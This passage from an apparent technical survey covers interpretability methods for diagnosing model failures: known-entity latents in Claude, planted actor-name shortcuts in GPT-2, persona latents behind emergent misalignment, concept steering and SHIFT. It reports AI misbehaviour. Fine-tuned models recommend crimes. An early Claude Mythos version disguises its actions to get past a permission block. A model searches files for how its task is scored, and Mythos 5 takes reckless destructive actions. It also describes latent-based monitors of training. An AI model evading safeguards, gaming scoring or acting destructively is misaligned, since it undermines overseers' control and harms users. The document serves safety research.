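| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" | Claude eventually declines |

In the suppression test on the Karpathy question, inhibiting the "known answer" latents stopped the original failure, and Claude refused to answer. The Batson result shows that the same latents can also produce the failure where it did not occur before. But inhibiting them on the Jordan question made Claude doubt a fact it knew, so this change pushes Claude toward uncertainty whether or not the latents were right to be active. The refusal on the Karpathy question therefore doesn't show that they were wrongly active there. Suppressing them would also be a poor general repair, because it could make Claude doubt other facts it knows.

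The changes also had to be large compared with the latents' normal activations, and raising "unknown name" did not make Claude decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues take these two results as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The researchers did not report a rewording test on the Karpathy question. Comparing Karpathy with Batson is informative, but it changes whom the question is about. An engineer could instead keep Karpathy as the subject and replace his name with a description of his career. If Claude identified him and "known entity" stayed active, the trigger would be the person rather than the particular words, which affects whether the case counts as a surface failure at all. Karpathy's name is obviously relevant to a question about his papers, but its familiarity is irrelevant because Claude may have learned who someone is without learning the title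 of anything they wrote. In ordinary use, familiarity is probably a good guide to whether Claude has learned more about a person, which would explain why training connected the two.

The labels also lead to different diagnoses. "Known entity" was rightly active, because Claude does recognise Karpathy, so any fault in that concept is a harmful association. "Known answer" misfired if Claude did not know any of Karpathy's papers. Lindsey and colleagues inferred from the wrong answer that it did not, but Claude might know a paper and still fail to retrieve it. Asking Claude whether Karpathy wrote each of several real papers would help to settle which is true.

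Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, which Lindsey and colleagues cite, gives some independent support for the general mechanism. It used SAEs to find directions for known and unknown entities, and showed that these directions affect a model's judgement of whether it can answer. We can't tell from the Karpathy case or the sports questions how many made-up answers arise this way. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, and estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

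### Actors' names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted the cause of a failure themselves, whereas the researchers studying Llama and Claude had to infer a cause they could not check. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify two-sentence excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. One pair was Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, though the researchers note that they chose the actors arbitrarily.

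Eshuijs and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned to associate actors' names with positive or negative reviews from just 72 training reviews, about 0.3% of the total. With the original names, the model classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly. Accuracy fell to 54% when they replaced the actor's name with the one linked to negative reviews. For negative reviews, inserting the name linked to positive ones lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. The average loss was 33 percentage points, and it rose to about 72 points when the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews.

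GPT-2 still learned to predict a review's label from a name when 20% of the reviews containing that name had the opposite label. Accuracy fell less in this case, by about 4 points according to the paper's text and 9.6 according to its chart.

Swapping the name is a rewording test, because a review is just as positive whoever starred in the film. Eshuijs and colleagues also used path patching to look for the parts of GPT-2 that responded to the swap. They took 200 positive reviews containing the negative name and ran GPT-2 three times on each. The first run used the original review. The second replaced the name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens, and they stored the activations. The third used the original review again, but replaced a single component's activation with the stored one. They let this change affect the output only directly, not through other components,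 and measured how much it changed one label's lead over the other.

Repeating this for each component identified a few attention heads near the end of the model. The most important was head 2 in layer 11, followed by two heads in layer 10. These heads, which Eshuijs and colleagues call Label Heads, attended more to the planted name than to a random one, and their output favoured the label that went with the planted name. A second round of patching showed that the heads depended on the neuron layers at the name's position, especially the first. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that these layers retrieve what GPT-2 has learned about the actor, and that the heads then copy it to the position where the model chooses a label.

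GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so if a review begins with Adam Sandler's name and then praises the film, the evidence that the attention heads take from his name is fixed before the praise begins.

To check that they had found the main route, Eshuijs and colleagues gave GPT-2 reviews containing a random name and replaced only the activations along this route with those from the same reviews containing the negative name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the negative name was in the text. The route therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect on positive reviews, and for 69% of the effect on negative reviews, where the same name raises accuracy.

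They then turned the finding into a method for scoring input tokens, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads whose output changes the lead by more than a set threshold. The score of token *i* is then:

HTA(*i*) = sum over the selected heads of *A<sub>i</sub>* × LD(*x<sub>i</sub>W*)

*A<sub>i</sub>* is the share of attention a head gives to the token when the model is about to choose a label. *x<sub>i</sub>* is the hidden state at that token before the head's layer, and *W* is a learned weight matrix that turns the hidden state into what the head would copy. LD is the resulting difference between the logits of the two labels.

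Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "Sandler", and what it copies from there favours "negative" by 5. The token's score is 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the head gives 5% of its attention to "wonderful", and what it copies from there favours "positive" by 4, that word's score is 0.05 × −4 = −0.2. "Wonderful" is connected to its label nearly as strongly as "Sandler" is, but the head hardly attends to it. For a single head, the token scores add up to the head's effect on the lead, apart from some rescaling that the formula leaves out.

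Eshuijs and colleagues tested how well the scores distinguish planted names from random ones in 1,000 positive reviews. HTA did about as well as LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for many altered copies of a text, and both did better than integrated gradients. The gap between the scores of planted and random names was wider with HTA, which makes it easier to set a cut-off without knowing the shortcut in advance. HTA needs only one run of the model, whereas LIME needs a thousand or more. But the comparison favours HTA, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after discovering how GPT-2 processes these same names.

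The suppression test consisted of switching off the selected heads. The figures before the change follow from the accuracies and differences that Eshuijs and colleagues report:

| Review | Name in the review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Linked to negative reviews | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Positive | Linked to positive reviews | 97.7% | 89.4% |
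| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Linked to positive reviews | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative | Linked to negative reviews | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Switching off the heads hardly changed accuracy on reviews with their original names, so the heads were doing little else that GPT-2 needed for this task. The average loss of accuracy from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6. Accuracy also fell where the planted name had been giving away the right answer, as expected if the heads carry the shortcut. The repair was much less complete for negative reviews with the positive name, where accuracy remained 11 points below that for negative reviews with original names. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that other heads can compensate for those switched off.

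This is much stronger evidence than there is for Llama's verse neurons or Claude's known-entity latents, since Eshuijs and colleagues ran both tests and knew the right diagnosis beforehand. However, they found a route through the model rather than a named concept. The relevant concept could be "Adam Sandler", which was correctly active but had a harmful association with negative reviews, or "negative opinion", which was wrongly activated by a name. The name is a spurious input feature in either case, and switching off the heads interrupts its effect without showing which explanation is right.

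It is less clear how well the method would find a shortcut that nobody had planted. On reviews without planted names, HTA gave a high score to the rating "4/10", a known shortcut in this dataset that LIME and integrated gradients largely missed. In one review, it also gave the highest score to part of the director Tarantino's name. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest this may be another natural shortcut, but they did not test it by swapping the name.

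A high score can also mislead, because a token's hidden state includes information from the words before it. In "4/10", HTA gives more weight to "10" than to "4" because the rating is complete only at "10". If GPT-2 had processed a whole sentence correctly and stored its meaning in the hidden state of the final full stop, HTA might give the full stop a high score.

Rare shortcuts were harder to locate. As Eshuijs and colleagues put the names into fewer training reviews, the effect spread over more components, and eventually the most important head responded no differently to a planted name than to a random one. By then the shortcut also did little damage, lowering accuracy by less than 2 points when the names appeared in 0.03% of the reviews.

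## Failures that began with a harmful learned concept

Replacing one actor's name was enough to change GPT-2's verdict on a film review, but other failures persist however the user words the question, and sometimes whatever the question is about. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) using programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

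### The "toxic persona" latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied what such training changes inside a model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first reproduced the effect in other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one subject made it misaligned in general, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. The original model suggests freelance work and selling valuables, while the model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

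Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A GPT-4o grader applied this standard to each model's answers to 44 prompts.

They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o, which was trained only to predict text. They ran the chat model on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents and graded the answers. They kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

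The most effective latent ranked only tenth by activation, and none of the nine above it were among the final ten. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as airmen joking about an attack on a crowd. In chats, it activates strongly on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model, but reduced it less in the model trained on bad legal information.

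Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm. Different latents also lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with "toxic persona" increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with "sarcasm/satire" produced factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mix of misbehaviours found in any of the fine-tuned models, so "toxic persona" was probably only part of the cause.

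Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for why fine-tuning a model on bad car advice leads it to give harmful advice on other subjects. During its original training, a model learns to write in the voice of many kinds of character, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Fine-tuning favours any internal change that makes the bad car advice more probable, and strengthening a character who gives bad advice does this for thousands of examples at once. The same character would also recommend crimes, so the model starts to recommend them too.

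An experiment with reinforcement learning gives this explanation some support. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, so the model had no wrong answers to copy. It still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The grader's scores contain much less information than thousands of written answers, which suggests the training strengthened something the model already had.

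By the definitions above, "toxic persona" misfires in these models, because a question about making money contains no toxic character. The link from the concept to the output is correct, since a villain might recommend robbing a bank. Unlike the misfire on "9.11", this one has no obvious trigger in the text. The activation rose on average across 44 varied prompts, so rewording any one of them would probably not lower it. As before, the diagnosis depends on how the latent is described. If it stands for a toxic character whose words come next, it is correctly active, because the fine-tuned model is about to write like one.

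The latent can also become more active without any visible failure. When 5% of the training answers were wrong, its activation had risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when wrong answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The latent's activation is therefore more useful for warning about a model than for explaining any one answer.

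To repair the insecure-code model, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it again on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced them to 0.5%. After further training, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. The health advice may have stopped the model from generalizing the bad behavior without removing the behavior itself. An engineer who checked only the 44 prompts would have considered both repairs nearly complete.

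### Weakened assistant latents

The search for latents that had become more active would have missed any that had become too weak. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most during fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of those that proved important relate to answering questions or giving advice.

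The latent whose activation had fallen the most was also the best at repairing the misaligned models. Adding it back brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1%. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. In web documents, it activates on instructional text that reads somewhat like ChatGPT's writing. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

Subtracting these latents from the original model had a weaker effect. Many latents that could repair a misaligned model had only a limited ability to misalign a good one, whereas the toxic and sarcastic latents could do both. OpenAI concludes that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it.

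A weakened assistant latent is an example of a needed concept that stays inactive. But restoring it could repair the model even if its weakening had not caused the failure, because extra support for a helpful answer can outweigh whatever supports the harmful one. Subtracting the latent from the original model had a limited effect, which suggests that weakening it is not usually enough by itself to cause the failure. In the misaligned models, the weakening may therefore have combined with another change that supported harmful answers.

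### Persona latents in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect the model that OpenAI studied. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, had independently begun a similar search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and compared the hidden states just before each reply. They then selected ten latents in each model that seemed relevant, with help from descriptions written by Claude. One of the Llama latents activates on requests for the model to drop its safeguards and act evil.

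Setting the ten latents to zero significantly reduced misaligned answers in each model but did not eliminate them. Arditi and Chen were surprised to find that many of these latents had also become more active in models fine-tuned on good medical advice, though less than in the misaligned models. An engineer who compared the faulty model only with the original would therefore overestimate how much of the change came from the bad advice. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses such latents and that any further training slightly weakens this suppression.

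Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, allowed for this by comparing models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject. They used four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They picked 126 latents with relevant descriptions from those that had changed most, and steered the well-behaved models with each. Only 25 caused misalignment.

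| Model | Most effective latent | Misaligned answers when steered with it | Highest rate after fine-tuning on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Each fine-tuning figure is the highest of those for medical, legal and security advice. The figures in the paper's summary are lower for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%). The steering figures include only strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, a limit that some of the fine-tuned models exceeded.

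Vetter and colleagues repeated the steering in three of the models with 50 latents chosen at random from those that had changed most. These produced misaligned answers at average rates of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by description. Strong steering alone therefore does not explain the effect. The size of a latent's change in activation did not predict how well it steered the model. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the most effective latent was only tenth in their ranking.

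Restoring weakened latents also reduced misalignment in these models. In Llama fine-tuned on bad medical advice, adding the latent for statements about the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. Models fine-tuned on bad security advice were harder to repair.

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether text that activates a persona latent is enough to produce the failure. They fine-tuned three of the models on human-written web documents that strongly activated one of these latents. This produced few misaligned answers and often made the models incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents did cause misalignment, in up to 10.8% of answers. A harmful concept in the training text was therefore not enough by itself. It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing made the difference.

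### One latent at the top of two lists

The latents that change most are often not the ones that matter, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to choose candidates in two faulty models. The first had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of completions from it, with one misaligned and one acceptable completion for the same prompt in each pair. The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they sampled 148 pairs for it.

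For each faulty model, the researchers compared the top 100 latents by attribution difference with the top 100 by activation difference from a separate, well-behaved model. They subtracted each latent from the faulty model and added it to the well-behaved one. In the misalignment study, GPT-5 graded the resulting answers. In both studies, the latents chosen by attribution had a larger average steering effect. In the first study, many of these latents also had directions close to tokens such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

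The same latent came first by attribution in both studies. It was also the best of all the candidates at steering the well-behaved models toward each fault. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%. (These are probably percentage points, as in the OpenAI team's 2025 paper.)

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this latent "provocative". The tokens closest to its direction include "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt". GPT-5 described the web passages that activate it most as long political arguments, and the answers the model gives when steered with it as provocative and aggressive. The name fits the steered answers better than the passages. An engineer who saw this latent labeled "political argument" might not connect it with flattering a user.

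### A shared cause or a strong lever

The steering results show only that adding enough of the "provocative" latent to a well-behaved model can produce either fault, although Dupre la Tour and Mossing write that the latent "causes both phenomena". In Gemma 3, steering with the "harmful jailbreak persona" latent produced misaligned answers far more often than fine-tuning on bad advice did, so the size of a steering effect doesn't measure how much the latent contributed to the original fault.

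The attribution results are better evidence of a cause, because they come from the faulty models' own answers and take into account how active the latent was. But the latent could rank first among two million and still have a small share of the total attribution. Some of the effect attributed to it may also belong to other latents with overlapping directions. Wang and colleagues found that their ten most effective latents had directions more similar to one another than those of random latents. A latent in the middle of such a group could top both lists because part of each neighbour's effect is attributed to it.

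Suppressing the "provocative" latent in each faulty model would be a more direct test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did subtract latents from both models, and many of the 100 chosen by attribution reduced the faults. But their figures of 53% and 40% describe the effect of adding the "provocative" latent. An engineer needs to know how many failures disappear when that latent returns to its average.

In the work on open models, adding the latent "prescriptive gender morality" to the well-behaved Gemma 2 had a stronger effect than adding any other latent tested, but subtracting it did not reliably repair the misaligned versions of Gemma 2. Subtracting another latent, "megalomaniacal declarations", reduced their misalignment to about 1%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the latent produces misalignment through the same mechanism as the faulty model.

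Even if both of OpenAI's faulty models depended on the "provocative" latent, the faults could have different origins. Bad health advice might have strengthened the latent in one model, while training that rewarded agreement with users might have strengthened it in the other. If the faults had the same origin, a model with one would probably show signs of the other, and further training that repaired one would probably help with the other. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report checking for either effect. Their results make it likely that the latent contributed to both faults, but do not establish that the faults had the same origin.

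An experiment on emergent misalignment comes closer to testing a shared cause, because it intervenes during the training that produces the fault. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same reply after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the hidden states reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted the four main directions of this difference in each of four subjects. The average overlap between subjects was 0.51, where 1 means an identical set of directions, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions. The model therefore had a representation of recklessness that was largely shared across subjects before any fine-tuning on bad advice.

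Nadaf then removed these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The directions can therefore cause misalignment, and in this experiment fine-tuning did not produce it without them.

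The second conclusion is limited because removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left nothing to spread. The experiment therefore can't separate what causes the behaviour to spread from what causes the model to learn it. Nadaf also tried to remove the problem by editing the model's weights after training, but none of the three methods worked. All of these results come from a single author's tests on one model.

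### Refusal activations in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs makes a stronger claim about repair in its March post. It reports that controlling concepts reduced Steerling-8B's share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The test used prompts from the WildGuard dataset about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Guide Labs also says that concept control reduced harmful answers by more than fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 corrective examples did.

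Guide Labs was testing its own model, and it describes the test as an initial evaluation. The fine-tuned model wasn't Steerling-8B, so the comparison doesn't show how well fine-tuning would have worked on Steerling-8B. Guide Labs also doesn't report how often concept control made the model refuse harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would score 0% on this test.

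Concept control includes two methods. One suppresses the concepts that were active during a harmful answer. The other overwrites the harmful prompt's activations with those from a reply such as "I cannot help with that". In one place the post attributes the 29% to both methods combined, and in another to each method separately, so the effect of suppression alone is unclear.

Overwriting the activations may be a useful safeguard, but it can't test a diagnosis, because the new activations are the same whatever the old ones were. For example, an engineer might blame a harmful answer on a concept about explosives when the real cause was a memorised document. Replacing the activations with those from a refusal would still make a refusal more likely, so the engineer would see the expected improvement even though the diagnosis was wrong. The model would probably also refuse harmless requests, such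 as one for a pancake recipe.

To test the diagnosis, the engineer could suppress only the explosives concept and, as a control, separately suppress another concept with a similar attribution. Even if only the first change fixed the failure, that would not show that the explosives concept was wrongly active, since a question about how to make an explosive device should activate it. Steerling-8B is a base model without the training that teaches chat models to decline such requests, so the more basic fault may be that it had no learned tendency to refuse.

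Overwriting also requires deciding beforehand which prompts are harmful. A system that could do this reliably could send a fixed refusal without running the model.

### Concept readings in 2026 system cards

In most of these experiments, researchers either created the fault or chose prompts that would provoke it. Anthropic has also published concept readings from misbehaviour it came across while developing its models. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, its April 2026 safety report on that model, describes how Anthropic's coding software blocked an early version from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get past it by disguising what it was doing, but another automatic check stopped it.

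During this and similar episodes, latents for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic concludes that these early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear. The activations are consistent with that conclusion, but the concealment latent might also activate just because the text is about permissions and security checks.

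To monitor training, Anthropic selected latents for deception, unsafe behaviour and other concerns, then periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages. It flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

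In one transcript, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. The procedure flagged the transcript because a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. This example shows that the procedure can lead reviewers to real misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how often the latent is active during such misbehaviour or how often it is active when there is none.

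Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes broader monitoring, in which Anthropic trained probes (classifiers that read a concept from the model's activations) and ran them on every transcript during most of the later training. The card reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal readings indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive.

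If that interpretation is right, the concept of a transgressive action is active in the model but fails to prevent the action, so teaching the model to recognise such actions would not address the fault. Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, which Anthropic cautions are not reliable readouts. Even if they were accurate, they would not show whether the concept was discouraging the action too weakly or encouraging it. Suppressing the concept and measuring whether reckless actions became more or less frequent would help to distinguish the two.

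## Spurious correlations that the model has learned as concepts

The models fine-tuned on bad advice gave harmful answers without any trigger in the user's words. In the earlier example of a surgeon taken for a nurse, the trigger was the word "she". That failure involves both a spurious input feature, the word itself, and a harmful association, the link the model learned from gender to profession. A developer can't control how people write biographies, so they have to fix the problem inside the model or in its training data.

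### Two cues that predict the same label

A model can learn a spurious correlation only if the correlation is present in the training data. Suppose a developer wants a classifier that distinguishes computer code from prose, but all the code in the training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A rule that separates Spanish from English fits every training example as well as one that separates code from prose, so the training loss doesn't favor the intended rule.

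Researchers tried this with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. After they fine-tuned it on Spanish code and English prose, it sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. They then set 37 properties of text against one another in the same way, in 1,326 combinations, and fitted one number to each property, which they call its feature strength. The difference between two strengths predicts how strongly the classifier will follow one property over the other when they conflict. For example, with invented strengths of 9 for language and 4 for code, the log-odds should favour the language-based label by 5. When the researchers left one pair out of the fit, the strengths still correctly predicted 92.4% of the time which of the two properties the classifier would follow.

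Language was among the strongest properties, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. A developer who trains a classifier to detect lies could easily end up with a detector for something that merely accompanied the lies in the training set. Naming the intended property in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model toward using it, but did little for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. Which property a probe detected depended mostly on how far each property shifted those activations on average. The researchers had AI systems run many of the experiments. They thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but put the chance that their overall account is right at about 80%.

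### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues built a case of this kind for a repair method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). From Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, they kept only those of male professors and female nurses for training, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Most methods for removing a spurious correlation need some labelled examples that break it, in this case female professors or male nurses, but SHIFT relies on a person's judgement instead.

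Marks and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier. They ran each biography through Pythia-70M, averaged the hidden states over the biography's tokens and fitted a linear probe to the averages, leaving the language model unchanged. They did the same with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google.

Next, they estimated how much each SAE latent contributed to the classifier's correct answers on the training biographies, using a latent value of zero as the baseline. They kept the latents whose contribution was above a threshold, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. Attribution can't separate the spurious latents from the relevant ones, because on these biographies a latent for gender and a latent for nursing both make the right answer more probable.

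The researchers therefore looked up each latent on Neuronpedia and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They rejected 55 of Pythia's latents and 43 of Gemma's. One rejected latent activates on female-related words in biographies of women and raises the scores of "husband" and "née". A latent they kept activates on "RN" and "nurse". They then set the rejected latents to zero and, keeping them at zero, retrained the linear probe on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

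They tested each stage on biographies of equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is the share of biographies in which the classifier's answer matches the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman). A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
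|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| After removing latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The last row shows the performance of the same kind of classifier trained on data with no shortcut. SHIFT with retraining came very close to that performance without using any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses.

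One can work out from these figures how the classifiers did on the biographies that break the correlation. Let *P* be the accuracy on profession and *G* the accuracy on gender. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer that is right about profession also matches gender. For a female professor or a male nurse, it is right about one and wrong about the other. Since each pair makes up half of the test set:

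accuracy on female professors and male nurses = *P* − *G* + 50%

For Pythia, accuracy on these people is 24.5% at first, 84.5% after removal and 91.1% after retraining. The original classifier was therefore wrong about three-quarters of them, although its overall accuracy of 61.9% might suggest that it had learned something weakly useful.

Gender is not the reason Gemma's figures after removal look worse. Its accuracy on female professors and male nurses averaged 74.5%, and its accuracy on its worst group was 50.0%. The worst group must be one of these two, because if it were male professors or female nurses, the other of that pair would need an accuracy above 100%. Accuracy was therefore about 50% on one of the first two groups and 99% on the other, so the classifier no longer sorted by gender but predicted one profession far too often. Removing 43 latents had presumably shifted the balance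 between the two answers, which retraining can easily correct.

### Controls and their limits

Removing the same number of randomly chosen latents changed almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which latents the researchers removed. Marks and colleagues also had a program choose latents using gender labels from the balanced set. Before retraining, the program's choice and the human choice both gave 88.5% for Pythia. For Gemma, the program's choice gave 80.8%, compared with 76.0% for the human choice.

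Neurons worked much less well. People could not interpret them, and even when the program used the gender labels to choose them, Pythia's accuracy on profession was only 75.5% and its answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time. The neurons that mattered most for gender also helped it recognise professions, so suppressing them removed useful information too. This is a good argument for using SAEs here. Human raters also found the latents in this task easy to interpret, giving them an average of 81.5 out of 100, against 52.8 for random latents and 36.0 for the neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers, who may have scored more generously than other people would.

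A simpler method did better than the table might suggest. It gives a probe only the similarity between each biography and 20 chosen words, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "faculty". With Gemma, this probe reached 90.2% on profession and 50.1% on gender, much better than SHIFT before retraining and not much worse than SHIFT afterwards. With Pythia it was weaker, at 83.3% and 60.1%. The developer has to list in advance what should matter, whereas with SHIFT, a person identifies what should not matter after seeing the latents. The list is easy to write for nurses and professors but would be harder to write for a concept like "gives honest advice".

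Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT works even when its users don't know the unwanted signal in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the people who judged the latents had also chosen the training set and knew that it contained a gender shortcut. Someone who didn't know might reasonably have kept a latent for "husband" because biographies mention husbands.

By the definitions used here, the rejected latents were not misfiring, because they activated on words about women in biographies of women. Pythia had learned to represent gender during its original training, and the probe then wrongly learned to treat gender as evidence of profession. SHIFT fixed the probe's error by deleting the concept. That is harmless in a classifier with a single task, but a model that also has to choose between "he" and "she" would need those latents.

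### From a list of latents to a circuit

The latents that SHIFT presents for judgement come from a sparse feature circuit, which is a graph of the latents and SAE error terms that contribute most to an output, with estimated links between them. Marks and colleagues tested such circuits on grammar, where a model has to choose "has" or "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees". They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

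(*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>)

*m* is the lead of the correct verb, and "empty" means that every component is at its average. If the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 in the empty one and 3 with only the circuit, the share is 0.75. In Pythia, about 100 nodes were enough to preserve most of the lead, while preserving half of it took around 1,500 neurons. The test left out the first third of each circuit because the early layers respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words.

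A circuit that preserves most of the behaviour can still be too large to read. To annotate every node for the sentence about the teacher, the researchers cut the circuits down to 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. These smaller circuits each preserved only 21% of the lead. The researchers could still describe a sensible procedure, in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry this information past the words in between. But an engineer who finds an innocent explanation in a circuit this small has not ruled out that a shortcut contributes to the other 79%.

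### Later uses of the method

Several later papers have taken up SHIFT, mostly to compare SAEs rather than to check whether the method finds unknown shortcuts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model, or with a probe trained to recognise the spurious signal. The program removes the latents that contribute most to this probe and scores the SAE by the share of the lost accuracy that it recovers:

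(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version of this score, computed on the biographies and on Amazon product reviews. It reports that people and language models agreed that the automatically selected latents matched the intended concepts. Automatic selection makes large comparisons practical, but a probe for gender needs gender labels, and the main attraction of SHIFT was that it didn't require them.

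The score also combines two effects that a debugger would want to separate. Calculated from the figures for Marks and colleagues' classifiers before retraining, it would be 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma, even though removal had taken away Gemma's reliance on gender at least as thoroughly as Pythia's. Gemma would score low because its answers had also shifted toward one profession.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies SHIFT with SAEs specialised in rare concepts, and also selects the latents automatically. The results for one version are identical to those Marks and colleagues reported for Pythia (88.5%, 54.0% and 76.0%), so it is unclear whether this was an independent replication.

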